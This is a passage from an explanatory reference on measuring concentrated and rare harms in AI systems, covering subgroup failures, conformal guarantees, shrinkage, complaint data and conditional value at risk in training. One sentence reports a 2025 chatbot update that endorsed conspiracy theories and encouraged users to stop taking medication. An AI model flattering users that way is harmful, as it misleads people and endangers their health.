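Sex and skin type are obvious traits to check, but a medical system can also fail on a kind of case that nobody thought to label, a problem known as *hidden stratification*. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined software for detecting collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. The software was scored by the chance that it would rate a random X-ray with a collapsed lung as more suspicious than a random one without a collapsed lung, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

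Software for detecting collapsed lungs scored 0.87 overall. A radiologist who reviewed its errors noticed that many of the missed cases had no chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat the condition. The software scored 0.94 for patients with a drain and only 0.77 for those without, whose untreated condition can be life-threatening. About 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set had a drain, so the overall score mostly reflected patients whom doctors had already treated.

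A low score for a subgroup doesn't always matter. In another test, on X-rays of bones and joints, the score was 0.91 overall but 0.76 for degenerative joint disease. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues thought the lower score was unlikely to affect patients much, because the disease is rarely an urgent or unexpected finding.

Driverless car software may similarly overlook some kinds of pedestrian. *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* (Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern, 2019) found that standard detection models were more accurate for pedestrians with lighter skin. Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested eight pedestrian detectors and reported accuracy 19.67% higher for adults than for children, and a 7.52% difference between lighter and darker skin. Their revised study, *Bias Behind the Wheel*, still reported a large difference for children (20.14%), but its summary no longer included one for skin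 tone, so the evidence about children is firmer. These tests used only camera images, while Waymo's cars also have lidar and radar, so the results are weak evidence of how often such cars hit children.

### Guarantees that hold on average

Some developers offer a statistical guarantee that the error rate will stay within a limit. A guarantee that covers only the average doesn't limit the error rate for small groups. A system that is always wrong for a tenth of its users and never wrong for the rest still meets a 10% limit.

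*When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (Zhong, Wang et al., 2026) audits a guarantee of this kind for forecasts of Alzheimer's disease. A model uses data from one clinic visit to predict a patient's brain measurements and cognitive scores one, two and four years later. A method called *conformal prediction* then puts a band around each forecast. For a 90% band, analysts measure the model's errors on patients it was not trained on, then make the band just wide enough to cover about 90% of those patients. If new patients come from the same population, the band will contain the true values at least 90% of the time, even if the model is inaccurate.

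The audit covered nine traits in two sets of patients, with two models and coverage targets of 90% and 95%. One trait was unavailable in one set, which left 68 combinations. For nearly every trait, the researchers named the highest-risk group before looking at the results. Overall coverage stayed on target, but coverage for the high-risk group was more than a percentage point below target in 57 of the 68 combinations.

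The paper's abstract attributes all 57 failures to bands set for the whole population, but this doesn't match the paper's results table. The count seems to include any combination in which either of two standard methods failed. Population-wide bands failed for 44% of the high-risk groups, and separate bands for each group failed for 71%.

With population-wide bands, coverage for patients at high genetic or clinical risk was on average 6.1 percentage points below target (95% interval 3.3 to 8.9). The average shortfall for demographic groups was zero, but with one of the two models, the 90% bands covered only about 85% of visits by people aged 80 and over, in both sets of patients.

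Population-wide bands miss too often for some groups because everyone gets the same width, even though the model makes larger errors for those groups. More data on the same population would not help. Separate bands for each group fix this, but each band is then based on fewer patients. If an analyst has n patients from a group and makes the band as wide as the largest error among them, the band misses a new patient only when that patient's error is larger still. Each of the n + 1 patients is equally likely to have the largest error, so this happens with probability 1/(n + 1). A 90% band therefore needs at least nine patients from the group, and a 95% band needs at least 19.

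*Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms* (Syed and Yasaei, 2026) found a similar failure in intensive care. In the study, 71% of alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerous fast heart rhythm, were false. Syed and Yasaei's software silences alarms it rates as probably false, and they aimed for 95% confidence that no more than 5% of the silenced alarms are genuine.

The overall error rate stayed within the limit in testing, but it was higher for recordings with no usable pulse signal from a blood-pressure line or fingertip sensor. In that group, 16 of the 213 silenced alarms (7.5%) were genuine, compared with 180 of 6,133 (2.9%) in recordings with all the signals present. The group's error rate exceeded the limit in two of three repetitions of the experiment.

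The figures combine three repetitions on the same alarms, so they are weaker evidence than 213 separate alarms would be. They also don't show that a genuine alarm is more likely to be silenced when the pulse signal is missing. Showing that would require the total number of genuine alarms in the group, including those the software left on. Still, a hospital could avoid the risk by having the software leave on every alarm that lacks a pulse signal. The software would then silence only about 3% fewer false alarms than it does now.

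Showing that the rate is below a limit in every group takes much more data. By the rule of three, about 60 silenced alarms, none of them genuine, are enough to show with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of silenced alarms are genuine. To make the same claim about 20 groups at once, an analyst has to divide the 5% chance of error among them. Each group then needs 117 silenced alarms, none of them genuine, for a total of 2,340.

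### The worst of 20 equally safe groups

Someone has to come last even when every group is equally safe. Suppose a fleet drives the same distance in each of 20 districts, with the same true injury rate, and the counts follow the Poisson distribution. If 10 injuries are expected in each district, the chance that a particular district has at least 15 is 8.3%. The chance that at least one of the 20 does is

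1 − (1 − 0.083)²⁰ ≈ 82%

The result depends strongly on how many injuries each group can expect:

| Expected injuries per group | Chance the worst of 20 is at least 50% above its true rate | Chance it is at least double |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 94% | 48% |
| 10 | 82% | 7% |
| 20 | 36% | 0.1% |
| 50 | 1% | Under 0.01% |

So an operator with about 10 injuries per district would report an alarming worst district in most years. The next year a different district would probably be the worst, and the operator might wrongly credit its own efforts for the first district's improvement.

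The usual safeguard is the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the acceptable chance of a false alarm by the number of groups. Without it, an analyst who tests each district at the 5% level would flag any district with 16 or more injuries, and would flag at least one safe district 63% of the time. The correction makes false alarms rarer by raising the threshold to 21 injuries, but the analyst would then detect a district twice as dangerous as the rest only 44% of the time, instead of 84%.

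Syed and Yasaei faced the same trade-off when choosing a rule for silencing alarms. In a strict version of their test, they could certify a rule in 7 of 15 trials when they considered 30 candidates, but in only 1 of 15 when they considered 885. The larger set offered more choice, but each rule had to pass a much stricter test.

Small numbers also limit what the Alzheimer's audit can show about any one group. With one model, the population-wide 90% band covered 33 of 40 visits by patients with the most severe dementia, rather than the expected 36. If the visits were independent, a result at least this bad would occur by chance about 10% of the time. The shortfall in coverage across many of the high-risk groups is stronger evidence.

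### Combinations of traits and missing records

Splitting people by several traits at once can reveal a problem that splitting them by one trait hides. In Britain, police use face recognition software to compare a suspect's picture with more than 19 million custody photographs. The National Physical Laboratory tested the software for the government and found that, at one setting, the rate of false matches was 0.04% for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. But the 5.5% rate hid a large difference between Black men, at 0.4%, and Black women, at 9.9%.

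The number of groups grows quickly as traits are combined. Nine traits with two values each produce 2⁹ = 512 groups, so a fleet with 10,000 recorded injuries would average about 20 per group. The smallest groups may also be the ones at most risk. Zhong and colleagues looked at Alzheimer's patients in one dataset who had both severe dementia and a gene variant that raises the risk of the disease. The population-wide 90% band covered only 64% of these patients' visits, and a band for everyone with the gene variant covered 73%. The researchers had only about a dozen visits from which to build a band for patients with both traits.

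Analysts can't calculate a rate for a group that nobody recorded. Syed and Yasaei's data did not identify the hospital, the maker of the monitor or the patient, so they could divide the alarms only by the available signals. *Beyond Metadata* (2026), a study of medical imaging, notes that the failures that matter to doctors often don't match the information developers have. Conditional value at risk avoids this problem because it doesn't require groups.

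### Borrowing information from other groups

When a group is too small for a reliable estimate, an analyst can combine its own rate with the overall average. This is called *shrinkage*, because it pulls extreme rates towards the middle:

estimate = w × (group's rate) + (1 − w) × (average rate)

The weight on a group's observed rate is w = τ²/(τ² + s²), where τ² is the variance of the true rates among groups and s² is the variance that chance adds to that group's observed rate. A group with a lot of data has a small s², so its estimate stays close to its observed rate.

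Suppose the average is 10 injuries per million miles, and the districts' true rates have a standard deviation of 2, so τ² = 4. One district has 20 injuries in a million miles. At the average rate, the sampling variance of its rate, s², would be 10, so the weight on its own rate is w = 4/(4 + 10) = 0.29 and the estimate is about 12.9. If the district instead had 200 injuries in 10 million miles, s² would be 1, w would be 0.8 and the estimate would be 18.

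Shrinkage works well for the 20 equally safe districts because it removes most of the differences that chance produced. But if the small district's true rate is 20, the estimate of 12.9 greatly understates the danger. The method makes estimates more accurate for typical small groups but less accurate for unusual ones, which is a serious flaw in a tool for finding concentrated harm. An analyst should therefore publish the original rate and its margin of error next to the shrunken estimate.

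Zhong and colleagues avoided ordinary shrinkage because pulling every band towards the population's width would have made the bands too narrow for the patients whose forecasts were worst. They gave each group its own band but never let it be narrower than the population-wide one. They also reused the data more efficiently, so that a typical group had about 78 visits to set its band instead of 17. Together these changes brought coverage up to target for 91% of the high-risk groups, with bands typically 1.2 times as wide as a population-wide band. Coverage for the rarest combinations was still below target.

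### Searching for failures

Software can look for groups on which a model fails, even if nobody has defined them in advance. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues used *clustering*, which sorts cases by how similarly the model represents them, and then compared the clusters' error rates. Among collapsed-lung cases, 84% of a low-error cluster had a chest drain, compared with 17% of a high-error cluster. A doctor comparing the two clusters would probably have spotted the difference. But the method failed on X-rays of bones and joints, where degenerative disease made up 12% of one cluster and 8% of the other.

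*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) suggests one reason for such failures. Developers train models to ignore irrelevant variation, such as small differences in how a machine takes an X-ray. If that variation causes errors anyway, the model may not represent the affected images similarly, so clustering won't group them together. An automated search also makes many comparisons, so a high error rate in one cluster may be due to chance unless it recurs on new data.

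Complaints from the people a system harms are another source of information. A complaints database can't provide a rate of harm, because it has no record of users who had no complaint. But *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu et al., 2025) shows how to infer a group's relative risk from its share of the complaints. Suppose a group submits β times as many complaints as its share of users would predict, and its number of complaints per harm is at most b times the average. Its risk of harm is then at least β/b times the average. With β = 1.75 and b = 1.25, for example, the group's risk is at least 40% above average.

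They tried the method on American reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, after COVID-19 vaccination. They analyzed the reports in order of arrival and tested 29 groups defined by age and sex, correcting for the number of groups. Depending on the version of the test, the method flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 34 to 69 reports, between 22 February and 28 March 2021, before published studies confirmed the pattern.

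This test had the benefit of hindsight because the researchers already knew to look for myocarditis. The method also depends on b, which can't be determined from the reports alone. If news coverage makes young men twice as likely as others to report a heart problem, they will look twice as badly affected. If a harmed group rarely complains, perhaps because its members don't speak the language of the form, the method may miss it.

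In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) say they know of no public system of this kind in mainstream use for AI products. Social media sometimes serves as a substitute. In April 2025, users complained online that an update to ChatGPT endorsed conspiracy theories and encouraged people to stop taking their medication, and OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later. That fault affected users of all kinds and produced striking screenshots. Complaints about a less striking fault that affected only a few people would have been much less likely to spread. Mozilla collected reports more systematically, through a browser extension, and found that YouTube's recommendations of regrettable videos affected non-English speakers most.

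### Closing the gap by making people worse off

A developer under pressure to treat groups equally can do so by harming more people in the better-off group, which philosophers call *levelling down*. Version C of the chatbot is an example. If the company replaced version A with C, the gap between the groups would fall from 7 per 1,000 to 0. The rate of harm would fall from 10 to 9 per 1,000 for second-language speakers, but it would triple from 3 to 9 for native speakers.

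The British police case shows that reducing a gap between groups can have drawbacks. Wilding and Boffey reported in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024 and raised the score a face needed to count as a possible match. This greatly reduced the bias, but the share of searches that produced a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Police forces complained, and the chiefs reversed the change the following month.

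A higher threshold can only reduce false matches, so the stricter setting was not levelling down for people at risk of wrongful suspicion. The people it may have harmed were victims of crimes that a correct match would have helped to solve. The drop from 56% to 14% doesn't show how large that harm was, because some of the lost matches would have been false. The police would have needed to count both the correct matches they lost and the false ones they avoided.

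A better system can sometimes reduce a gap without such a sacrifice. The new versions of the products tested in *Gender Shades* made fewer errors on darker-skinned women, and the products' overall error rates fell by 5.72 to 8.3 percentage points. The British government says the replacement it has bought for the police software has no statistically significant bias.

When a sacrifice is unavoidable, a developer can minimise the worst-group rate instead of the gap. This removes the incentive to level down, because harming a better-off group can never lower the highest rate. B beats C under this rule. But the rule doesn't count harm in the other groups as long as their rates don't exceed the highest one. A version with rates of 8 and 8 would score the same as B, with 5 and 8, so the developer should at least use the average to break ties.

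Following the rule can also cause much more harm than it prevents. In moving from A to B, the company harms nine more native speakers for every second-language speaker it spares. Azhir and colleagues warn that medical AI trained only for its worst cases could become much worse at common ones. They propose improving performance on rare cases while keeping performance on common cases above a fixed minimum. If the chatbot company set a limit of 4 harmed native speakers per 1,000, it would have to reject B and look for a smaller improvement on A.

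Mathematics can't determine where to put that limit, or how much extra weight rare cases deserve. Azhir and colleagues would have panels that include doctors, patients, economists and ethicists set the weights, and would require anyone who wants to give rare cases almost no weight to justify that choice.

Such a panel would also have to decide how much evidence it needs about a group before treating that group's rate as the worst. Otherwise, a developer whose system is equally safe for 20 groups could spend every year trying to improve the rate of whichever group looked worst by chance.

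## Conditional value at risk, the average of the worst outcomes

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average loss over a chosen share of outcomes at the bad end, such as the worst 1%. It comes from finance, where it is often called expected shortfall. It is most useful when losses vary in size. For harm that either happens or doesn't, CVaR is usually the average rate multiplied by a constant, unless the analyst applies it to risks instead of outcomes.

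### A threshold and the losses beyond it

The chosen share is called the tail share, α. *Value at risk* (VaR) is the smallest loss that no more than a share α of outcomes exceed, and it marks where the tail begins. CVaR is the average loss inside the tail.

Suppose driving system A causes a loss of 1 in 10% of trips, while system B causes a loss of 50 in 0.1% of trips. Over 10,000 trips, A has 1,000 slightly harmful trips and B has 10 very harmful ones. With α = 1%, the tail is the worst 100 trips:

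| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean loss per trip | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| VaR at 1% | 1 | 0 |
| CVaR at 1% | 1 | 5 |

Each of A's worst 100 trips has a loss of 1. Of B's worst 100, ten have a loss of 50 and the rest have none, so the average is 500/100 = 5. B's VaR is 0 because only 0.1% of its trips have any loss, and it would still be 0 if each of those losses were 5 million. An operator that replaced A with B could truthfully report that both the mean and the VaR had improved, although the average loss in the worst 1% of trips had risen from 1 to 5.

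Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, showed that CVaR is the solution to a simple minimisation problem. With this reference's α for the tail share, their formula is

CVaR = min over t of { t + (1/α) E[(L − t)⁺] }

Here L is the loss and t is a trial threshold. The term (L − t)⁺ is the amount by which the loss exceeds t, or zero if it doesn't. E averages that excess over all outcomes, and dividing by α gives the average excess per outcome in the tail. Adding t puts back the part of each tail loss that lies below the threshold.

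The threshold that minimizes the total is VaR. A small increase in t raises the first term by the same amount and lowers the second by that amount times P(L > t)/α, so the total falls as long as P(L > t) is greater than α. For system A, t = 0 gives 0.1/0.01 = 10, t = 1 gives 1, and t = 2 gives 2, so the minimum is 1. For system B, t = 0 gives 0.05/0.01 = 5 and t = 1 gives 1 + 0.049/0.01 = 5.9, so the minimum is 5.

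With this formula, a computer can find CVaR without first finding VaR. When the analyst has a sample of outcomes, the problem often reduces to linear programming, which computers solve efficiently. The formula also makes it practical to train AI systems to lower their CVaR.

Rockafellar and Uryasev assumed that losses vary continuously, but most car trips have a loss of exactly 0. Acerbi and Tasche (2002), in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, point out that definitions which agree for continuous losses can disagree when many outcomes share the same loss. For System B, the average of losses at or above VaR is 0.05, because VaR is 0 and every trip is included. The average of losses strictly above VaR is 50. Neither is the average loss over the worst 1% of trips, which the minimisation formula correctly gives as 5. Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002), in *Conditional value-at-risk for general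 loss distributions*, extended their theory to such cases.

If losses followed a bell curve, CVaR would add little to the mean and standard deviation, because it would equal the mean plus a fixed multiple of the standard deviation (about 2.06 for the worst 5% of outcomes). Rockafellar and Uryasev prove that, in this case, an investor who needs a given expected return would get the same portfolio by minimising CVaR, VaR or the variance. Crash losses look nothing like a bell curve, so the choice of measure matters for them.

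### Pooling risks

*Coherent Measures of Risk* (Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues, 1999) sets out four properties that a measure of risk should have, and calls a measure *coherent* if it has them all. Three are uncontroversial for safety. If one system's loss is at least as high as another's in every case, its score should be at least as high. Doubling every loss should double the score, and adding a fixed loss to every outcome should add that amount to the score. VaR can violate the fourth property, *subadditivity*, which requires the risk of two activities together to be no greater than the sum of their separate risks.

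Suppose two robotaxi companies each have an independent 0.8% chance of a serious crash on any given day, with a loss of 50. At α = 1%, each company's daily VaR is 0. If they merge, the chance of at least one crash a day is 1 − 0.992² ≈ 1.6%, so the merged company's VaR is 50. Pooling the risks raises VaR even though the cars are no more likely to crash.

A company can lower its reported VaR by dividing its risks into small pieces, which is worrying for safety. If a car has ten independent faults, each with a 0.8% chance of causing a crash on a given day, the VaR for each fault is 0, but the chance that at least one causes a crash that day is 7.7%.

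CVaR is 40 for each robotaxi company (0.008 × 50/0.01) and about 50.3 for the merged one, well below the sum of 80. The merged company's CVaR can never exceed that sum. It is the average loss on the merged company's worst 1% of days, which equals the first company's average loss on those days plus the second's. Each of these two averages is at most that company's average loss over its own worst 1% of days, which is its CVaR.

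In 2016 the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, replaced VaR with CVaR in its rules for market risk, largely for this reason. *Can a Coherent Risk Measure Be Too Subadditive?* criticizes subadditivity, arguing that if regulators let a merged insurer hold less capital than its two parts held combined, the risk that it cannot cover its losses may rise. This matters for setting financial reserves but doesn't affect comparisons of how much harm two systems cause.

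### A limit for every large group

CVaR also has a second form, which mathematicians call its *dual*, and this is what connects it to concentrated harm. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021), in *Boosted CVaR Classification*, write it for n recorded outcomes as

CVaR = max Σ wᵢLᵢ, where wᵢ ≥ 0, Σ wᵢ = 1 and wᵢ ≤ 1/(αn)

Lᵢ is the loss in outcome i and wᵢ is its weight. An ordinary average gives every outcome a weight of 1/n. CVaR is the largest average loss possible when each weight can be raised to at most 1/α times its ordinary value. With α = 1%, weights can grow by up to a factor of 100, so System B's bad trips can count as 10% of the total instead of 0.1%, which again gives 0.1 × 50 = 5.

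A group's average loss is a weighted average of all the losses. If the group makes up a share p of the n outcomes, each outcome in the group gets a weight of 1/(pn) and the rest get 0. The rules for weights allow this whenever p is at least α, so CVaR at α is an upper limit on the average loss of every group with a share of at least α. If a chatbot's CVaR at 5% is 3, no group that accounts for at least 5% of its conversations has an average loss above 3, whether the group is defined by a language, an illness or a trait nobody has thought of.

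The limit is looser for smaller groups. A group half the size of the tail could have an average loss of up to twice the CVaR.

### Harm that either happens or doesn't

An upper limit is only useful if it is reasonably close to the true figure. For yes-or-no harm it often isn't.

Suppose the loss is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. If p is below α, the tail contains all the harmful outcomes and some harmless ones, so its average is p/α. If p is α or more, every outcome in the tail is harmful and the average is 1. CVaR is the smaller of 1 and p/α, as Zhai and colleagues put it, so a system with a lower average rate of harm never has a higher CVaR. CVaR can even be less informative than the average. At α = 10%, a system that harms 20% of its users and one that harms 40% both have a CVaR of 1.

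Holland (2024), in *Criterion Collapse and Loss Distribution Control*, shows that many other cautious measures have the same weakness. An analyst might, for instance, apply some function f to each loss so that large losses count for more. With yes-or-no harm, the average of f(L) is

f(0) + p[f(1) − f(0)]

Whatever f is, this depends only on p, and it rises with p as long as f gives harm a higher value than no harm. A different formula can't recover distinctions that were lost in scoring.

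In the school-zone fleet, each mile either has an injury or doesn't, if we ignore the rare case of two injuries on the same mile. School zones make up 5% of miles, so we set α = 5%. CVaR is then 10/0.05 = 200 injuries per million miles under the old system and 4.8/0.05 = 96 under the new one. This upper limit on the school-zone injury rate has more than halved, while the true rate has doubled from 10 to 20. The limit is still correct, since 20 is below 96, but it can be calculated from the average injury rate and the school-zone share of miles alone.

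### Scoring severity

CVaR is more informative when losses can take more than two values, which requires a severity scale. In the earlier example, an update reduced a fleet's minor injuries from 990 to 470 but increased its severe ones from 10 to 20. Suppose each injury happened on a separate trip, out of a million trips a year, and let a minor injury have a loss of 1 and a severe one a loss of w.

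With α = 0.01%, the tail is the worst 100 trips. Before the update, it contains 10 severe injuries and 90 minor ones, so CVaR is (10w + 90)/100. After the update, CVaR is (20w + 80)/100. If w is 100, CVaR rises from 10.9 to 20.8.

The update makes CVaR worse for any w above 1, whereas it makes the mean worse only if w is above 52. To conclude that CVaR got worse, people only have to agree that a severe injury is worse than a minor one. This advantage depends on the tail being small. If α were 0.1%, the tail would include every injury in both years, and the break-even value of w would be 52 again.

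Grading errors can distort CVaR much more than the mean. Suppose all of a chatbot's replies are harmless and should get a loss of 0, but an automated judge mistakenly gives 0.5% of them a loss of 5. The mean rises to only 0.025, while CVaR at 1% rises to 2.5, because the mistakes make up half of the worst 1% of replies. Someone should therefore read the replies in the tail before relying on the CVaR figure.

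### Outcomes and situations

Whether a particular mile ends in an injury is partly luck. Of the new fleet's 480 injuries, 380 happened on ordinary roads, because the cars drive there so much. Most of the worst outcomes are therefore unlucky miles on the safer roads.

An analyst who wants to find the dangerous situations can replace each mile's outcome with its risk, meaning the expected number of injuries on a mile of that kind. Every ordinary mile then has a value of 4 per million and every school-zone mile has a value of 20. The riskiest 5% of miles are exactly the school zones:

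| Injuries per million miles | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Average rate | 10 | 4.8 |
| CVaR at 5% over outcomes | 200 | 96 |
| CVaR at 5% over situations | 10 | 20 |
| True school-zone rate | 10 | 20 |

CVaR over situations reveals the increase that both the average and CVaR over outcomes hide.

Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures*, prove in general that CVaR over situations equals the highest average loss in any hidden subgroup that is defined by the recorded features and makes up at least a share α of cases. CVaR over outcomes is also an upper limit on the average loss in such subgroups, but it is too high unless the recorded features completely determine the outcome.

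The paper illustrates the difference with simulated data. A minority of 15% of the points follow one pattern exactly, while the other 85% follow a different pattern with a lot of random noise. The straight line with the lowest average error fits the majority, with an average error of 1 for the minority and about 0.8 for the majority. Minimising CVaR over outcomes doesn't help the minority much, because the largest errors mostly come from noisy points in the majority. Only the method based on expected errors chooses a line that suits both groups.

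Zhai and colleagues give an example in which CVaR falls but the error rate stays the same. A model that is wrong on 10% of questions has a CVaR of 1 at α = 10%. If a system picks at random among five such models for each request, and no two of them get the same question wrong, it is still wrong 10% of the time. But no question has more than a 20% risk of a wrong answer, so CVaR computed from each question's risk is 0.2. The system spreads its errors over more questions, which helps people whose questions a single model would always have got wrong.

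Measuring the risk of a situation requires more than one outcome from it. A tester can easily get these from a chatbot by sending the same prompt a hundred times, but a car never drives the same mile twice under the same conditions. Duchi and colleagues therefore assume that similar cases have similar risks, so they can use outcomes from similar cases to estimate the risk of each one. The assumption is plausible for two quiet streets, but less so for the same street just before and just after a school closes for the day.

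CVaR over situations also depends on which features the operator records. Suppose a tenth of school-zone miles are driven when children are arriving or leaving, with 110 injuries per million miles at those times and 10 at other times. The average for school zones is still 0.1 × 110 + 0.9 × 10 = 20. The busy times account for 0.5% of the fleet's miles, so CVaR at 0.5% is 20 if the operator records only the type of road, and 110 if it also records the time of day.

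Duchi and colleagues raise a related problem with software that predicts reoffending. Two people charged with the same type of crime may face different risks because of their income or where they live, and if the data omit those facts, the method can understate the loss for one group. An analyst using CVaR doesn't have to decide in advance which cases form a group, but the useful version of CVaR still requires data that distinguish the cases.

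### Choosing the tail share

The choice of α can decide which system looks safer:

| Tail share | CVaR of system A | CVaR of system B |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (the mean) | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| 10% | 1 | 0.5 |
| 5% | 1 | 1 |
| 1% | 1 | 5 |
| 0.1% | 1 | 50 |

System B is better when α is above 5% and worse when it is below. An analyst who chooses α after seeing the results can therefore decide which system looks better. Fixing α in advance or publishing CVaR for a range of α values prevents this.

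According to Rockafellar and Uryasev, the usual choices of α in finance are 10%, 5% and 1%, but there is no particular reason why these should suit cars or chatbots. To protect groups, α should be no larger than the share of the smallest group that the analyst wants to protect. For the school-zone fleet, CVaR over situations at 10% rises from 10 to only 12, because half of the tail consists of ordinary miles. This is much smaller than the true doubling in school zones. With any α above about 13%, CVaR would have fallen, hiding the increase in school zones.

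*Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2018) works through two examples with data from several hidden populations. As α shrinks towards zero, the model with the lowest CVaR changes from one that is good on average to one that minimises the loss in the worst population, however small.

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, doubt that any single α suits every use of a language model. They suggest a small α for medical or legal advice, where a rare harmful answer can do great damage, and a larger α for casual conversation or creative writing, because too much caution makes the model less helpful and its answers less varied.

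The measure also depends on what α is a share of. Liu and colleagues take the worst share α of possible responses to each prompt, then average over prompts. This penalises a model that occasionally gives a terrible answer to a common question. But a dangerous kind of prompt that makes up 0.1% of the data still gets only 0.1% of the weight, as in an ordinary average.

### Estimating a tail from few cases

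By design, CVaR depends on a small part of the data. After 1,000 trips, an estimate at α = 1% uses only the ten worst. System B has a bad trip once in 1,000 on average, so there is a 37% chance that the sample contains none. The estimate is then 0, and B looks safer than A. There is a 37% chance of exactly one bad trip, which gives the correct value of 5, and a 26% chance of two or more, which gives 10 or higher.

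Estimating B's CVaR to within 20% takes about 96 bad trips, or 96,000 trips in all, by Kalra and Paddock's calculation. B's mean is just as uncertain in percentage terms, because it depends on the same few trips. Both are hard to estimate because the harm is rare, and no choice of formula removes that difficulty. CVaR clearly needs more data than the mean only when common, minor losses make up much of the mean, since those losses are easy to measure.

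Theoretical guarantees also weaken as the tail shrinks. When each of n situations has at least n repeated outcomes, Duchi and colleagues' limit on the estimation error is proportional to 1/(α√n). Reducing α from 10% to 1% therefore requires 100 times as many situations for the same guarantee. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya, 2026) uses a model of the whole range of possible losses. If δ is the model's typical error across all percentiles of loss, the error in CVaR is at most δ/√α. The same reduction in α raises this limit by a factor of only about 3.2. Both limits describe the worst case, and actual errors may be much smaller.

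Applying CVaR to situations raises the same problem as picking out the worst of 20 equally safe districts. With 10 injuries expected in each district, CVaR at 5% is the observed count in the worst district, which averages about 16. At 25% it is the average of the worst five, or about 14. The larger tail reduces the exaggeration but doesn't remove it, because the analyst is still selecting districts partly for their bad luck. Shrinking the district rates towards the average before calculating CVaR would help, though, as usual with shrinkage, it would understate the risk in a district that really is dangerous.

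### The price of caution

The main moral objection to CVaR is that choosing a system by its worst outcomes can increase total harm. System A has a lower CVaR than system B, but over a million trips it causes a total loss of 100,000, twice system B's 50,000.

The loss of 50 for each serious harm is already supposed to reflect how much more serious B's harms are. If 50 is right, B's 1,000 serious harms are as bad as 50,000 minor ones, while A causes 100,000 minor harms. A person who still prefers A may believe that 50 is too low. The remedy is then to raise it, and with any loss above 100 for a serious harm, the mean would favour A too.

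Some people would prefer A even with a scale they fully accept, because they think a given total of harm is worse when it falls heavily on a few people. Harsanyi's argument gives no support to this view, while Rawls's is more favourable to it. CVaR can't settle that dispute, but it doesn't have to replace the mean either. Liang and Yu (2026), in *Risk-Averse Inference-Time Diffusion Model Alignment with Finite-Sample Guarantees*, steer image-generating software with a weighted combination:

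(1 − λ) × mean + λ × CVaR

The weight λ runs from 0, which gives the mean, to 1, which gives CVaR. For the school-zone fleet, with CVaR at 5% over situations, the old system scores 10 for any λ, and the new one scores 4.8 + 15.2λ. The new system is therefore better unless λ is above about 0.34, so someone could give the school zones considerable weight and still accept it.

The right λ isn't obvious, because its effect depends on α. With CVaR at 1% over outcomes, the preference switches from B to A once λ is above 0.012. At that point, a loss in the worst 1% of trips already counts 2.25 times as much as a loss elsewhere, even though λ looks tiny.

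A regulator could instead set a limit on CVaR and choose the system with the lowest mean among those that meet it. Keswani and colleagues use a similar constraint to train simulated robots. They show that limiting the mean alone gives much weaker protection, because CVaR could still be as high as b/α when the mean is at most b. System B reaches that maximum, since 0.05/0.01 = 5.

A limit also makes it easy to calculate the harm caused by caution. If the regulator required CVaR over situations to stay at or below 10 injuries per million miles, the operator could not use its new driving system until it had fixed the fault in school zones. Each week of delay would mean about ten more injuries across the fleet, despite about one fewer in school zones.

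## Training AI systems to avoid rare bad outcomes

Developers can use a limit on CVaR to reject a finished system, but they can also train a system to have a low CVaR. This usually means changing the objective in *reinforcement learning*, where a system learns by trial and error. The system's *policy* is the rule it uses to choose actions. During training, the system attempts a task many times and receives a *reward* for good results, such as points for reaching a destination. The total reward over a run is the *return*, and training makes the actions that led to high returns more likely. Safety researchers often record a *cost* as well, which is the loss from harm during the run, such as a penalty for each collision.

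### A disaster that pays on average

Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the expected return. Suppose a delivery robot can choose between two routes, with these invented rewards and costs:

| | Short route | Long route |
|---|---|---|
| Reward per trip | 10 | 7 |
| Cost | 1,000 on 0.1% of trips | 2 on half of trips |
| Expected cost | 1 | 1 |
| Reward minus expected cost | 9 | 6 |
| CVaR of cost at 1% | 100 | 2 |

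If training subtracts the penalty for a disaster from the reward, the robot learns to take the short route, which causes a disaster about once in 1,000 trips. It would still learn this with a penalty of 3,900, because the short route would average 10 − 3.9 = 6.1 per trip, compared with 6 for the longer route.

Developers often cap the expected cost instead, maximising the expected reward subject to E[C] ≤ d, where C is the cost of a trip and d is the cap. If d is 2, both routes qualify and the robot takes the short one. A stricter cap can't exclude only the short route, because both routes have the same expected cost. Under the constraint CVaR(C) ≤ 2, with α = 1%, only the long route qualifies.

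Over 1,000 trips, the long route earns 3,000 fewer points than the short one. The total harm is still 1,000, but it comes from 500 scrapes instead of one disaster. As in the earlier choice between systems A and B, whether the caution is worth the lost points depends on how much worse a disaster is than the same total harm spread across many scrapes.

### Learning from the worst runs

Tamar, Glassner and Mannor (2014), in *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling*, worked out how to train a policy for CVaR directly. They measure returns instead of losses, so the tail consists of the lowest returns, and a higher CVaR is better. The policy has adjustable numbers θ, such as the weights of a neural network, and each update takes four steps:

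1. Run the current policy N times and record each return R.
2. Sort the returns and take the one at position αN from the bottom as the threshold v, which estimates the VaR. With 1,000 runs and α = 5%, this is the 50th lowest return.
3. Discard every run with a return above v.
4. For each remaining run, calculate R − v, which is zero or negative. Then change θ to make the actions in that run less likely, in proportion to how far its return fell below the threshold.

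In symbols, θ moves in the direction

(1/αN) Σᵢ (Rᵢ − v) Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

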